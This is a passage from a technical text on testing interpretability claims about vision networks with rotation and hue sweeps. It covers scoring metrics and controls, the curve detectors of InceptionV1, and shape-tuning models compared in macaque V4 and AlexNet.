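Rotating an image around its center moves everything except the center. In mixed3b, content five grid steps to the right of the center ends up five steps above it after a counterclockwise quarter turn, so a researcher who kept reading the old position would record the response to different content. For a single unit, the easiest solution is to cut out a patch centered on the unit's receptive field (the part of the image that can affect its response at that position) and rotate the patch around its own center.

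Gorton needed a method that worked for whole photographs and many positions at once, in order to train group crosscoders, sparse dictionaries that learn from the responses to all transformed versions of an image. There were 32 versions of each photograph: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their mirror images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a circular mask on the grid of responses, to exclude positions near the edge.
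2. Choose ten positions inside the mask, using the original image and favoring positions with strong overall activity.
3. Run each transformed image through the network, then apply the opposite transformation to the grid of responses.
4. Read the same ten coordinates from each realigned grid.

If the image turns 90 degrees counterclockwise, the grid turns 90 degrees clockwise, which brings the content back to its old coordinates. This changes the positions of the responses but keeps each one assigned to the unit that gave it, so a shift of activity from one curve detector to the next remains visible.

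The procedure interpolates twice at 12 of the 16 angles, first between pixels and then between grid positions. The second interpolation is much coarser and can flatten a narrow peak. In *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Motyka (2022) had a similar problem with shifts. After a layer halves the grid's resolution, shifting the image by 5 pixels should shift the responses by 2.5 positions. Motyka rounded such values down to whole positions, and the equivariance score dropped at regular intervals as the shift grew.

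A unit's response is more informative before ReLU than after. A zero after ReLU can mean that the unit was just short of responding or that other units strongly inhibited it, and the value before ReLU distinguishes the two. Cammarata and colleagues also express responses to drawn curves in standard deviations of the unit's activity across the dataset, which makes units with different scales comparable.

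### Rotating hue

A hue sweep moves nothing in the image, so it needs no realignment, but the colors themselves cause trouble. Hue rotation turns each pixel's color (R, G, B) around the gray line, which runs in the direction [1, 1, 1]. Lengyel and colleagues derive the formula, which for an angle θ is

R′ = (c + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B
G′ = (a + b)R + (c + a)G + (a − b)B
B′ = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (c + a)B,

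with c = cos θ, a = (1 − c)/3 and b = sin θ/√3. At 60 degrees, c + a and a + b are both 2/3, and a − b is −1/3. A dull orange pixel of (180, 90, 60) becomes

R′ = (360 − 90 + 120)/3 = 130
G′ = (360 + 180 − 60)/3 = 160
B′ = (−180 + 180 + 120)/3 = 40,

which is a yellowish green. The three values still add up to 330.

Rotating the hue of pure red, (255, 0, 0), by 60 degrees in RGB gives (170, 170, −85), but an 8-bit image cannot store the negative value. The nearest valid color is (170, 170, 0), and rotating that back by 60 degrees gives about (227, 57, 57), a duller red than the original. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* avoids this problem by using HSL, which describes each color by its hue, saturation and lightness. Adding an angle to the hue and wrapping around at 360 degrees always gives a valid color.

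| Original pixel | Rotation by 60° around the gray line | Shift by 60° in HSL |
|---|---|---|
| (180, 90, 60), dull orange | (130, 160, 40) | (150, 180, 60) |
| (255, 0, 0), pure red | (170, 170, −85), clipped to (170, 170, 0) | (255, 255, 0) |

*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* compared the two methods by shifting an image's hue and then reversing the shift. With clipping, the restored image differed from the original by more than 7%, except when the steps were thirds of a turn or there was no shift. With HSL, the difference was negligible. But the HSL shift isn't a true rotation, because it changes the sum of the orange pixel's values, which is now 390. Shifting an image's hue is therefore no longer exactly equivalent to shifting the filter's colors the opposite way. For synthetic stimuli, one can instead rotate around the gray line and choose colors pale enough to remain valid.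 The orange pixel's values stay between about 38 and 182 at every angle.

Neither method preserves perceived brightness. By the standard weights for human vision, full green is about 3.4 times as bright as full red and about ten times as bright as full blue. A unit that responds to brightness could therefore show a tuning curve for hue. One way to check for this is to record the unit's response to a gray image of matching brightness at each step. This check is rough because the network may not weight the three color channels as the eye does.

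Networks built to be equivariant to hue are useful for testing a color sweep because the right answer is known. Lengyel and colleagues put hue-rotated copies of each filter in the first layer, while *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* feeds hue-shifted copies of the image to the same filters. With four hues, the second design's equivariance error was more than a thousand times smaller. Part of that gap may come from the choice of test, which defined a hue change as a shift in HSL.

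Lengyel and colleagues also show that clipping can distort a sweep. When they shifted the hue of test images and clipped invalid color values, their network's accuracy peaked once for each filter copy, but the peaks differed in height. Without clipping, the peaks were equal in height. They also warn that many networks rescale red, green and blue by different amounts, after which a hue shift is no longer a rotation around the gray line. Researchers should therefore shift the hue before rescaling.

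### Comparing prediction and measurement

The four-unit circuit from the previous section can serve as a test case. At curve angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the symmetric weights predict responses of p = (0, 10, 0, 0) for the 90-degree unit. The version with one extra weight gives m = (5, 12, 0, 0). The correlation between the two curves is

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

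where m̄ and p̄ are the averages. Here r = 0.91, which sounds like a success even though the measured curve has a bump that the explanation did not predict. Correlation ignores differences in overall height and rewards a large peak in the right place.

A normalized error takes height into account. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* divides the size of the difference by the size of the sum:

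E = Σ|mᵢ − pᵢ| / Σ|mᵢ + pᵢ|.

For responses that are never negative, the ratio runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for curves that do not overlap. In the example, it is 7/27, or about 0.26. If a unit barely responds, both sums are close to zero, so the ratio means little.

Neither score shows whether the explanation does better than assuming that the transformation has no effect. For that, one can compute R² against a baseline of no change:

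R² = 1 − Σ(mᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(mᵢ − m₀)²,

where m₀ is the response to the original image. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting invariance, and a negative score is worse. The result depends on the starting image. If the original curve is at 0 degrees, m₀ is 5 and R² is 1 − 29/99 = 0.71. If it is at 90 degrees, m₀ is 12 and R² rises to 0.91 on the same measurements. For a truly invariant unit the denominator vanishes, so this score cannot test predictions of invariance.

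*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) reverses the transformation on each output, averages the results, and measures how far they spread around that average. This method treats all orientations equally. Many earlier measures compared only two versions of each input.

Many researchers compare whole grids of responses using cosine similarity, which is r without subtracting the averages. The grids (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are opposites, with a cosine similarity of 0 and a correlation of −1. Adding 1 to every value raises the cosine similarity to 0.8 but leaves the correlation at −1. Bruintjes and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network, where invariance scores based on cosine similarity rose and fell with the average activity of the layer (a correlation of 0.63, against 0.11 for scores based on r), so they used r. Motyka notes that their method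 can't score color changes, because it has to apply the input's transformation to the grid of responses too, and the grid has no colors to rotate. A color sweep instead needs a prediction of which unit's activity should pass to which other unit.

### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues measure what happens under an infinitesimally small transformation. For rotation R(θ), the Lie derivative of a function f is

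Lf(x) = d/dθ [R(−θ) f(R(θ)x)] at θ = 0.

The Lie derivative Lf(x) is the rate at which the result changes when we turn the image slightly and then turn the output back. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. If f outputs a single number with no position, such as the probability of "dog", there is nothing to turn back, and the Lie derivative is the slope of the tuning curve at the original angle.

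The slope is also zero at the top of a peak, so a sharply tuned curve detector looks invariant when the curve is at its preferred angle. For entire layers, the method turns the grid of positions back but leaves the units in their original order, so even a perfectly regular shift of activity between curve detectors counts as an error.

An advantage is that the error divides up by layer. Each layer contributes its own error, multiplied by how much the later layers amplify or weaken it, and the contributions add up to the error of the whole network. (Some may cancel, so their sizes need not add up.)

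In 2022, Gruver and colleagues applied the method to 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. More accurate models were more equivariant to shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than the other models, although convolution is meant to guarantee shift equivariance. Much of their equivariance error came from layers that shrink the grid and from nonlinearities such as ReLU. In transformers, the largest share came from cutting the image into patches. In ResNet50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for the other transformations as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing.

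These results describe models from 2022, and mainly their final outputs. Bruintjes and colleagues tested six ImageNet models and found more equivariance in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks than in those of transformers. This is compatible with the results above, because a model can become invariant in its late layers. Motyka reports that a vision transformer with little rotation equivariance in its intermediate layers was the most rotation-invariant of all the models after the final pooling step. An error score for the output is therefore a poor guide to how internal units will respond in a sweep.

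### Controls

Comparison with an untrained network is especially important when using the Lie derivative. Schlesinger and colleagues used LEE to rank several networks that process sets of points, and it placed an untrained network first and one with exact rotational equivariance last. The exactly equivariant network scored badly because LEE was calculated with the wrong transformation of its output. The untrained network scored well because its output was nearly constant, with a sensitivity to the input more than 700 times lower than that of the others. Two other measures, including the researchers' own, gave the correct order. Reporting the range of the raw responses next to the score would show when a network scores well only because its output barely changes.

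An untrained network also shows how much equivariance comes from the design. For this reason, *REViT-v2* (2026), which builds rotation and reflection symmetry into a vision transformer, measured the equivariance error of a model with random weights on 1,024 ImageNet images. Training can increase this error, as Edixhoven and colleagues found in the last stage of a ResNet18 with built-in rotated filters trained on ImageNet.

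A correlation score needs a comparison with scores for random directions, meaning random combinations of a layer's units, especially if the researcher searches for the best match. If a sweep has 16 angles and the responses are pure noise, the best of 480 units would still typically correlate with the prediction at about 0.7. Real tuning curves are smooth, which makes chance matches even more likely. Running the same search over random directions shows how high a score must be to count. A positive control is also useful. Bruintjes and colleagues built two small networks by hand, one with symmetric filters and one with rotated copies, and confirmed that their measure gave each a perfect score.

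Every score needs repeat measurements that use other images, small shifts or separately trained networks, because a trained network normally gives the same response to the same image. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or curvature could move a response by several standard deviations, so one drawing per angle is too few. Reports of R² and the normalized error should include their spread across stimuli and starting angles.

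Retraining can separate a learned preference for certain angles from an effect of the pixel grid. Serences and a colleague (2021) trained VGG-16, another image classifier, on ImageNet photographs turned by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees. A bias that comes from the photographs should turn with them, whereas one that comes from the grid should stay where it was.

Finally, the researcher has to check that the network matches the one the explanation describes. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared the original InceptionV1, written in the TensorFlow framework, with the Lucent library's port to another framework, PyTorch. The port had slightly changed a layer that rescales each response according to the activity of other units, which significantly altered the model's behavior. Gorton corrected the layer before running any experiments. Without that correction, a tuning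 curve from the port could have contradicted the published ones even if the original explanation was right. Running the same images through both versions and comparing the responses unit by unit reveals such errors before a sweep begins.

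## Rotating curves: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a family of ten units in layer mixed3b, though they had expected to spend a week. They chose this family because researchers disagreed about whether units in vision networks respond to properties that a person could name. Most researchers accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw with a program, and the units are few enough layers from the pixels that a researcher can trace every connection back to the image.

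"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, so Cammarata and colleagues made four separate claims:

- **Causality:** the unit responds to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to appear alongside them.
- **Generality:** it responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of color, brightness and texture.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.
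- **Family:** the units together cover all orientations.

A sweep can test generality and family directly, because both concern what happens when one property of a curve changes. If the curves are drawn on an empty background, it can also support causality, since the objects that surround curves in photographs are absent. It can't establish purity because it includes only curves, so a unit that also responded to dog ears would pass the test.

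### Turning photographs

In the first sweep, Cammarata and colleagues took natural image patches that strongly excited one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family at each angle. They call the resulting plot a joint tuning curve. Each unit's response follows a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response falls, another's rises. Olah and colleagues credit Brian Wandell, a critic from the neuroscience community, with pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves.

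The researchers selected the patches because they excited the first unit, so the real test is how its neighbors respond. The neighbors could have not responded at any angle, or all responded at the same angle.

The photographs also show roughly how wide a bump is. For unit 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b), patches that left the sum before ReLU near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc, but some showed curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Curves further away gave the most negative sums. If the response reaches zero about 45 degrees to either side, each bump is about 90 degrees wide. Ten such bumps cover 900 degrees, or 2.5 times around the circle, so an average curve should excite two or three units.

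This sweep supports the claim that the ten neurons form a family, but it is only weak evidence that curves cause them to fire. Many of the images that most excite 3b:379 show clocks. Rotating a patch turns the clock's rim, its markings and everything else in view together, so ten detectors of clock rims could produce the same joint tuning curve as ten curve detectors.

### Drawing the curves

To test the units' responses to curves apart from objects such as clocks, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius. They showed each unit the full range of combinations and plotted its responses as a heatmap. Some of these plain drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to the dataset. The strongest responses came near the orientation and curvature they had expected.

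That number is less extreme than it sounds, because the positive responses of 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution. In an exponential tail, each further standard deviation is rarer by the same factor, while in a bell curve the factor keeps growing. Even so, a response this large to a bare arc shows that the unit doesn't need a clock, and that drawings can excite the network even if they look little like the training images.

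Cammarata and colleagues base the causality claim mainly on feature visualization, which starts from an image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise a unit's response. For the curve detectors, this always produced curves, even with an added term that rewarded varied images. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the response, but a person still has to work out which part matters.

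Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how well people do this. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, then two copies of a photograph, each with a 90-pixel square covered in a different place, and chose the copy that excited the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with feature visualizations as references, about the same as with ordinary photographs, and 60% of the time even with no references. The units came from the 3×3 and pooling branches, while the curve detectors of mixed3b are concentrated in the 5×5 branch, so the experiment does not show that anyone misread the curve detectors. But it is a reason to give more weight to the drawings, where the researcher knows exactly what changed.

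### Why the heatmap shows a triangle

In the heatmap, orientation runs from left to right, and curves go from nearly straight at the top to tight at the bottom. The region of strong response is a triangle, narrow at the top and wide at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the widening to the range of orientations a curve contains, which runs from a single direction in a line to every direction in a circle.

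The effect is large. A stretch of curve of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. For a stretch of 60 pixels, that is

- 14 degrees at a radius of 240 pixels
- 57 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels
- 115 degrees at a radius of 30 pixels.

A tight curve can therefore rotate a long way and still have some part at the angle that excites the unit. The same unit will respond over a wider range of rotations when tested with tight curves than with gentle ones, so the width of a tuning curve means little unless the researcher also gives the radius of the curves.

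The triangle does not prove that the unit detects curves. An edge detector would also respond to a tight curve over a wide range of rotations, because some short piece of the curve would lie along its preferred direction. At the very top of the heatmap, where the radius is effectively infinite, the curve detectors do respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. So they may respond to any shape that has a line in the right direction.

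### Angles in place of curves

Cammarata and colleagues could not draw every possible shape, so they tested angles, which have two straight arms and a corner but no curve. They varied each angle's orientation and its equivalent of a radius, as they had for the curves.

The predicted map follows from a little geometry. Suppose each arm tilts by φ away from a straight line, so that φ = 0 is a line and a larger φ is a sharper corner. If θ is the rotation of the whole drawing relative to the unit's preferred orientation, the arms lie at θ + φ and θ − φ. One arm lies along the preferred direction when

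θ = φ or θ = −φ.

A unit that responds to an arm in the right direction should therefore produce two lines in the map that meet where the angle is almost flat. Cammarata and colleagues found two such lines, with the strongest responses where the lines meet. They explain that the angle there is most like a curve in the preferred orientation.

A corner detector should instead respond most to a particular sharp opening at a particular orientation, which would appear as a single spot away from the point where the two lines meet. The result is therefore good evidence that these neurons are not corner detectors. It is weaker evidence that they are not edge detectors, since an edge detector would produce the same two lines and might also respond most where they meet, because both arms then lie along its preferred direction.

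A second, weaker set of responses appears on the right side of the map, where an arm again lies along the tangent of the curve but the inhibitory half of the angle faces outward instead of inward. An edge detector should respond equally strongly in both cases, because it doesn't distinguish the inside of a curve from the outside.

The researchers then made a series of stimuli that change gradually from an angle to an arc. Each rounder version produced a stronger peak response than the last, and the two lines filled in until they formed the triangle. This is the most useful control because neither an edge detector nor a corner detector would produce this result. Rounding removes the corner that a corner detector responds to. It also shortens the straight arms, so an edge detector should respond about as strongly as before, or less.

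| Stimulus | Expected from an edge detector | Expected from a corner detector | Result for the curve detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves from nearly straight to tight | strongest when nearly straight | weak, except perhaps for the tightest | strongest near the expected curvature, partial for straight edges |
| The same curve after a half turn | full response again | little response at either angle | no second peak in mixed3b |
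| Angles of varying sharpness | two lines, equally strong facing in or out | one spot at the preferred opening | two lines, weaker when facing out |
| An angle gradually rounded into a curve | steady or falling | falling | rising with each step |

*Zoom In* reported that, in tests with drawn stimuli, the units do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The heatmaps are consistent with this, but they show that the units' responses to curves and edges differ in degree, not in kind.

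### Filled and colored shapes

A thin arc has the same background on both sides. Filling in the shape turns the arc into a border between two regions, like the edge of a plate. A detector of thin lines should then respond much less. The response of a simple first-layer edge filter should depend on which side is lighter, and the response of a color-contrast unit should depend on which colors the program used.

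Cammarata and colleagues tested the curve detectors on filled shapes and colored ones, and the detectors still responded to curves. They consider these tests their strongest evidence for generality, which seems right, because photographs rarely show the same curve in several colors.

The claim that the curve detectors are "invariant to color" needs a qualification, though. Their feature visualizations have opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, and Olah and colleagues note that the units prefer the two sides to differ in color. This preference is consistent with color invariance if a color difference adds to the response but the particular colors hardly matter. In that case, swapping red and green should change the response little, while turning a colored picture gray should lower it somewhat. Testing a few colored versions is enough to rule out a detector of red curves, but not to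 produce a tuning curve for hue.

### Wisps

The heatmaps also show thin streaks inside and around the triangles, where a change in angle or curvature too small to notice moves the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call these streaks wisps and conclude that the curve detectors are fragile. Their explanation, in which the response falls gradually as a curve turns away from the preferred orientation, does not predict the wisps.

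A jump of several standard deviations is too small to move a peak that reaches 24. It matters more on the slopes, where it could make a unit appear to respond more strongly to a curve at 30 degrees than to one at 25. The problem may also be worse than the maps show. The program varied two properties, whereas an image for InceptionV1 has about 150,000 pixel values, and Cammarata and colleagues suspect that this larger space contains more harmful changes. They saw the same fragility in other families, as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1, the second layer.

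Aliasing is one possible cause. The network has halved its grid's resolution twice by conv2d1, so moving a thin line slightly could change how the remaining positions sample it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) added blurring filters inside networks to reduce aliasing. One of these filters made the predicted class flip 22.3% less often when the image shifted, and also made predictions more stable under rotation.

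Another possible cause of the jumps is interference from other features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major reason why imperceptible changes can fool a network. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the model was. Training for robustness also changed the amount of superposition, both in toy models and in ResNet18.

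Neither work examined curve detectors, and both causes could contribute. Retraining InceptionV1 with blurring filters and recomputing the heatmaps would be a reasonable test, since wisps caused by aliasing should fade.

### Gaps in the circle

To compare whole families of units, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the radial tuning curve, which plots orientation around a circle and response as distance from the center. Each unit's responses form a petal that points toward its preferred orientation. *Curve Circuits* later used the same kind of drawn stimuli to compare the units with a hand-built copy of them (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

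The ten petals of mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart and leave no such gaps, so the real spacing must be uneven. It is therefore only approximately true that each 36-degree turn moves a curve from one unit's preferred orientation to the next. Some turns move the curve to an orientation where none of the ten units responds strongly.

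The same article states that the units collectively span all orientations, but it also shows gaps in their coverage. Cammarata and colleagues partly explain this by noting that mixed3b also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps. If so, the layer comes closer to covering all orientations than the ten units do. This claim is weaker than the original but easier to defend, and Gorton later supported it by finding sparse autoencoder features at several of the missing orientations.

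Similar plots have since appeared for other networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) drew radial tuning curves for sparse autoencoder features in the second layer of a vision transformer, and found that each feature responds at a specific angle and that together they span the circle. This suggests that dividing orientations among several detectors is not unique to convolutional networks. However, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the wedges in InceptionV1 as fragments of a single circle of orientations, so separate detectors may not be the best way to describe the result.

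### Echoes in earlier layers

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. Those in conv2d2 are either concentric-curve units, which respond to several nested curves of the same orientation, or combed-edge units, which respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. Both kinds respond most strongly to one range of orientations and more weakly to orientations 180 degrees away. Cammarata and colleagues call these weaker responses echoes. The curve detectors in mixed3a also have echoes, but those in mixed3b do not.

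An echo makes sense for a unit built from edges. The bottom of a bowl and the top of an arch both run horizontally at their midpoints, so a detector assembled from short horizontal pieces would find something to respond to in either. The weights also suggest why the echo disappears. A curve detector in mixed3b has negative weights from earlier detectors of the opposite orientation, like the units in the four-unit circuit used above as an example. If the early responses to a curve at 0 degrees include an echo of 3, they might be

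(10, 4, 3, 4).

Each later unit subtracts the response of the opposite early unit. The 0-degree unit then has 10 − 3 = 7, and the 180-degree unit has 3 − 10 = −7. ReLU turns the −7 into zero, which removes the echo.

The echoes are therefore some of the best evidence in the article that the sweeps and the weights support the same explanation. Someone who knew only the negative weights could have predicted that echoes would shrink or vanish between mixed3a and mixed3b. But a high enough threshold in the later layer would also remove a weak second response. The sum before ReLU can distinguish active inhibition from a threshold. If the opposite curve actively inhibits the neuron, the sum should be strongly negative, as it was for photographs of badly misaligned curves. With a threshold alone, the sum would be no lower than for an image without any curve.

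### What the sweeps left out

A sweep can only measure the properties that a researcher thinks to vary. The feature visualizations showed small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which the drawn curves lacked. These lines raise the response slightly. Cammarata and colleagues call this effect combing and see it in curve detectors in many models. They suggest that the network may have learned this preference from wheel spokes and clock markings, or that it is a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector, but they do not favor any one explanation. A program could easily add such lines to the drawn curves and measure how much they raise the response.

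A sweep can be misleading by itself. When tested on drawn curves, unit 406 of mixed4a looks like an upward-facing curve detector with unexplained activity at two other angles. Tests on photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which the tuning curve gave no sign of. The extra peaks come from other parts of the rim, and Cammarata and colleagues think it is better to call the unit a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

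### Looking for a second function

To test purity, one has to look at whatever excites a unit in ordinary images. Cammarata and colleagues did this for 3b:379, which responds in only 11% of cases across the dataset. They drew a fixed number of images from each range of activation, in steps of 100, so that rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of the images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups:

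- a curve close to the unit's preferred orientation and crossing most of the image
- an imperfect curve, for example one that is too flat or has an angle in it
- a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation
- no curve.

The groups separated clearly by activation, with good curves at the high end. The separation was less clear at the low end, where many images that weakly excited the unit were in the group without curves. Because weak responses are far more common than strong ones, these images outnumber the clear curves.

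Counting images may be the wrong measure, however, since a weak response has little effect on later layers. Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each activation level by its size:

contribution of level a = a × probability of a.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches each give a response of 10, another 10 each give a response of 200, and the rest give none. The weak responses add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 2,000, so 1% of the patches supply two thirds of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

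That leaves 45%, which is a lot for a unit that supposedly has one function. Cammarata and colleagues explain it by labeling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. They support this with attribution, which multiplies each response in mixed3a by its weight to 3b:379 to show which parts of an image raised or lowered the unit's sum. The calculation is slightly inexact because it skips one ReLU inside the branch. In many of the images labeled as having no curve, attribution revealed faint curves that the labeler had missed. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell whether the subtle ones were real.

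This is plausible, but it uses the network under test to correct the human labels. An attribution picture shows what excited the units of mixed3a, and reading it as a curve requires trusting the interpretation of those units. A more independent check would be to have a second person relabel the doubtful images with the contrast raised and the attribution hidden.

Cammarata and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these two experiments, the images sorted at different activation levels and the attribution, that any secondary function must be rare. They do not count the unit's weak responses to edges and angles as a second function, because the network's way of detecting curves would naturally produce them. Olah and colleagues add that they see no sign of a second cause in the weights, though they do not understand the role of many small weights, and they accept that some rare secondary case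 could remain.

If a stimulus appears in one of every 2,000 images, a random sample of 800 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no examples of it. The labels also cover only one of the ten units, although Cammarata and colleagues expect the same approach to work for the rest.

The purity claim also depends on which units the researchers counted as curve detectors. They classed a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations as a double curve detector, so it does not count against the claim that curve detectors are pure. Unit 359 of mixed3b is one such unit, and Gorton found that a sparse autoencoder splits it mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double one. The ten units were therefore chosen partly because each responds to curves around a single orientation.

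## Rotating shapes and objects: tests on less tidy units

For most units, researchers haven't traced a mechanism as fully as they have for the curve detectors. The explanation may be only a formula fitted to the unit's responses, or a label such as "detects a scooter seen from the left". Either one implies a tuning curve, so a rotation sweep can test it. The formula tested most thoroughly on network units comes from work on monkeys.

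### A formula for outlines

V4 is an area midway through the primate visual system, after the cells that detect edges and before those that respond to whole objects. In a 2001 study, Pasupathy and Connor recorded 109 V4 cells in two macaques. They built 51 closed shapes from four to eight curved segments each and showed every shape at up to eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Symmetric shapes needed fewer rotations, so there were 362 images in total.

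Many cells seemed to respond to a certain curvature at a certain angle around the shape's center, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The angular position and curvature (APC) model turns this into a formula. Each piece j of the outline has a curvature c_j, from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp point, and an angle a_j around the center. The predicted response is

R = k × max over j of [exp(−(c_j − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a_j − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)].

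Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, σ_c and σ_a set how far a piece of the outline can differ from them, and k sets the scale. The formula uses only the piece that matches best.

Rotating the shape by θ adds θ to every a_j and doesn't change the curvatures, so the formula predicts a tuning curve for every shape. For a cell with σ_a = 23 degrees, the response to a teardrop falls to exp(−45² / (2 × 23²)), or 15% of its peak, when the teardrop's point is 45 degrees from the preferred angle. A shape with identical points at both ends gives two equal peaks per full rotation, although the cell has only one preferred feature.

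The model describes responses but doesn't explain the computation behind them. Researchers also fit it to responses to rotated shapes, so unless they hold back some of that data, it doesn't predict those responses in advance the way a set of weights does.

### A half turn that separates two formulas

The spectral receptive field (SRF) model is an alternative to the APC model for the same V4 cells. It predicts a cell's response as a weighted sum over the image's power spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own orientation, fineness, strength and phase (where its crests lie), and the power spectrum records the strength of each wave but not its phase. Moving a shape changes only the phases, so the SRF model explains why V4 cells tolerate changes in position without further assumptions, and a translation test could not have counted against it.

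A half turn could. Write F(u, v) for the wave content of an image f(x, y). Turning the image by 180 degrees gives f(−x, −y), whose wave content is F(−u, −v). Because pixel values are real numbers, this is the complex conjugate of F(u, v), which has the same size:

|F(−u, −v)|² = |F(u, v)|².

The SRF model therefore predicts equal responses to a shape before and after a half turn, whatever weights the researcher fits. The APC model predicts very different responses if the shape has a sharp point on only one side. Other rotations are less useful because they change the spectrum, so both models can predict a change in response.

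Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, used this difference to reanalyze the 109 cells. The 42 shapes with a full set of eight rotations each supplied four half-turn pairs. For each cell, they correlated the responses within these pairs and compared the result with the cell's own baseline from the other rotations. They needed the baseline because a positive correlation alone doesn't support the SRF model, since a cell may respond strongly to some shapes at every rotation. One cell, for example, had a correlation of 0.46 for half turns and 0.47 for pairs at other angles.

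For 68 cells, the half-turn correlation was close to the baseline. A few cells had correlations well above it, as the SRF model predicts, and some had negative correlations. Simulated SRF cells with realistic noise had much higher half-turn correlations than the real cells, while those of simulated APC cells were in about the same range as the real ones.

The researchers also fitted both models to 75% of the data and tested them on the rest. A nine-parameter version of the curvature (APC) model predicted 77 of the 109 cells better than the SRF model, which had 153 weights. The SRF model did not outperform the curvature model on any of the 20 cells that the curvature model fitted best. However, the SRF model explained 54% of the variance in one of the most SRF-like cells, while the curvature model explained only about 20%. This cell preferred shapes stretched horizontally, whichever end pointed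 left. The half-turn test therefore ruled out the spectrum as a general account of V4, but it did not show that the curvature model is right for every cell.

### The same shapes in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed the 362 images to AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, and three fully connected ones, FC6 to FC8. A unit in a fully connected layer gives one response per image, rather than one at each position in a grid, and has a separate weight for every position in the layer below. Counting each convolutional unit once, at the center of its grid, gave 22,096 units.

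The shapes were white on black and at most 32 pixels wide. They excited most units, although AlexNet had learned only from photographs. But 13% of the units responded to none of the shapes and 7% to just one, and the researchers excluded units whose responses were sparser than any in V4. They also excluded Conv1, because its filters span only 11 pixels.

To fit the model, they tried 16 values for each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. In every layer from Conv2 on, the median correlation was somewhat above the monkey cells' median of 0.48. But noise in the recordings lowers the monkey cells' scores, and AlexNet has no such noise. After they corrected for it, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. The best units in the network reached nearly 0.8. The model still leaves about 40% of the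 variance in those units' responses unexplained, and 75% for a unit with a correlation of 0.5.

In an untrained copy with random weights, only 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none came near the best trained units. A second control shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. Pospisil and colleagues report that 99% of the shuffled units scored below 0.07 and 99% of the real ones scored above it. That threshold looks too low for a correlation. With 362 images, a single unrelated formula would exceed 0.07 about one time in eleven, and this procedure picks the best of 65,536 formulas. If 0.07 is a squared correlation, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, which is more believable and still far below the good fits.

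A high correlation could also mislead about what a unit detects. Unit 113 of Conv2 fitted the model about as well as any unit, with an apparent preference for sharp points at the upper left. But the photographs that excited it most contained lines at one orientation, and lines roughly perpendicular to these suppressed it. Shapes with a point at the upper left happen to have long edges at the orientation that excited the unit, so it seemed to detect points when it was detecting lines.

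When the shapes were 13 pixels left of center, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but the ranking of the shapes by response was almost unrelated to the ranking at the center. A V4 cell that responds most strongly to upper-left points should do so wherever the shape lies in its receptive field.

Pospisil and colleagues summarized this test in a score for translation invariance:

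TI = Σ Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ SD(p_i) SD(p_j),

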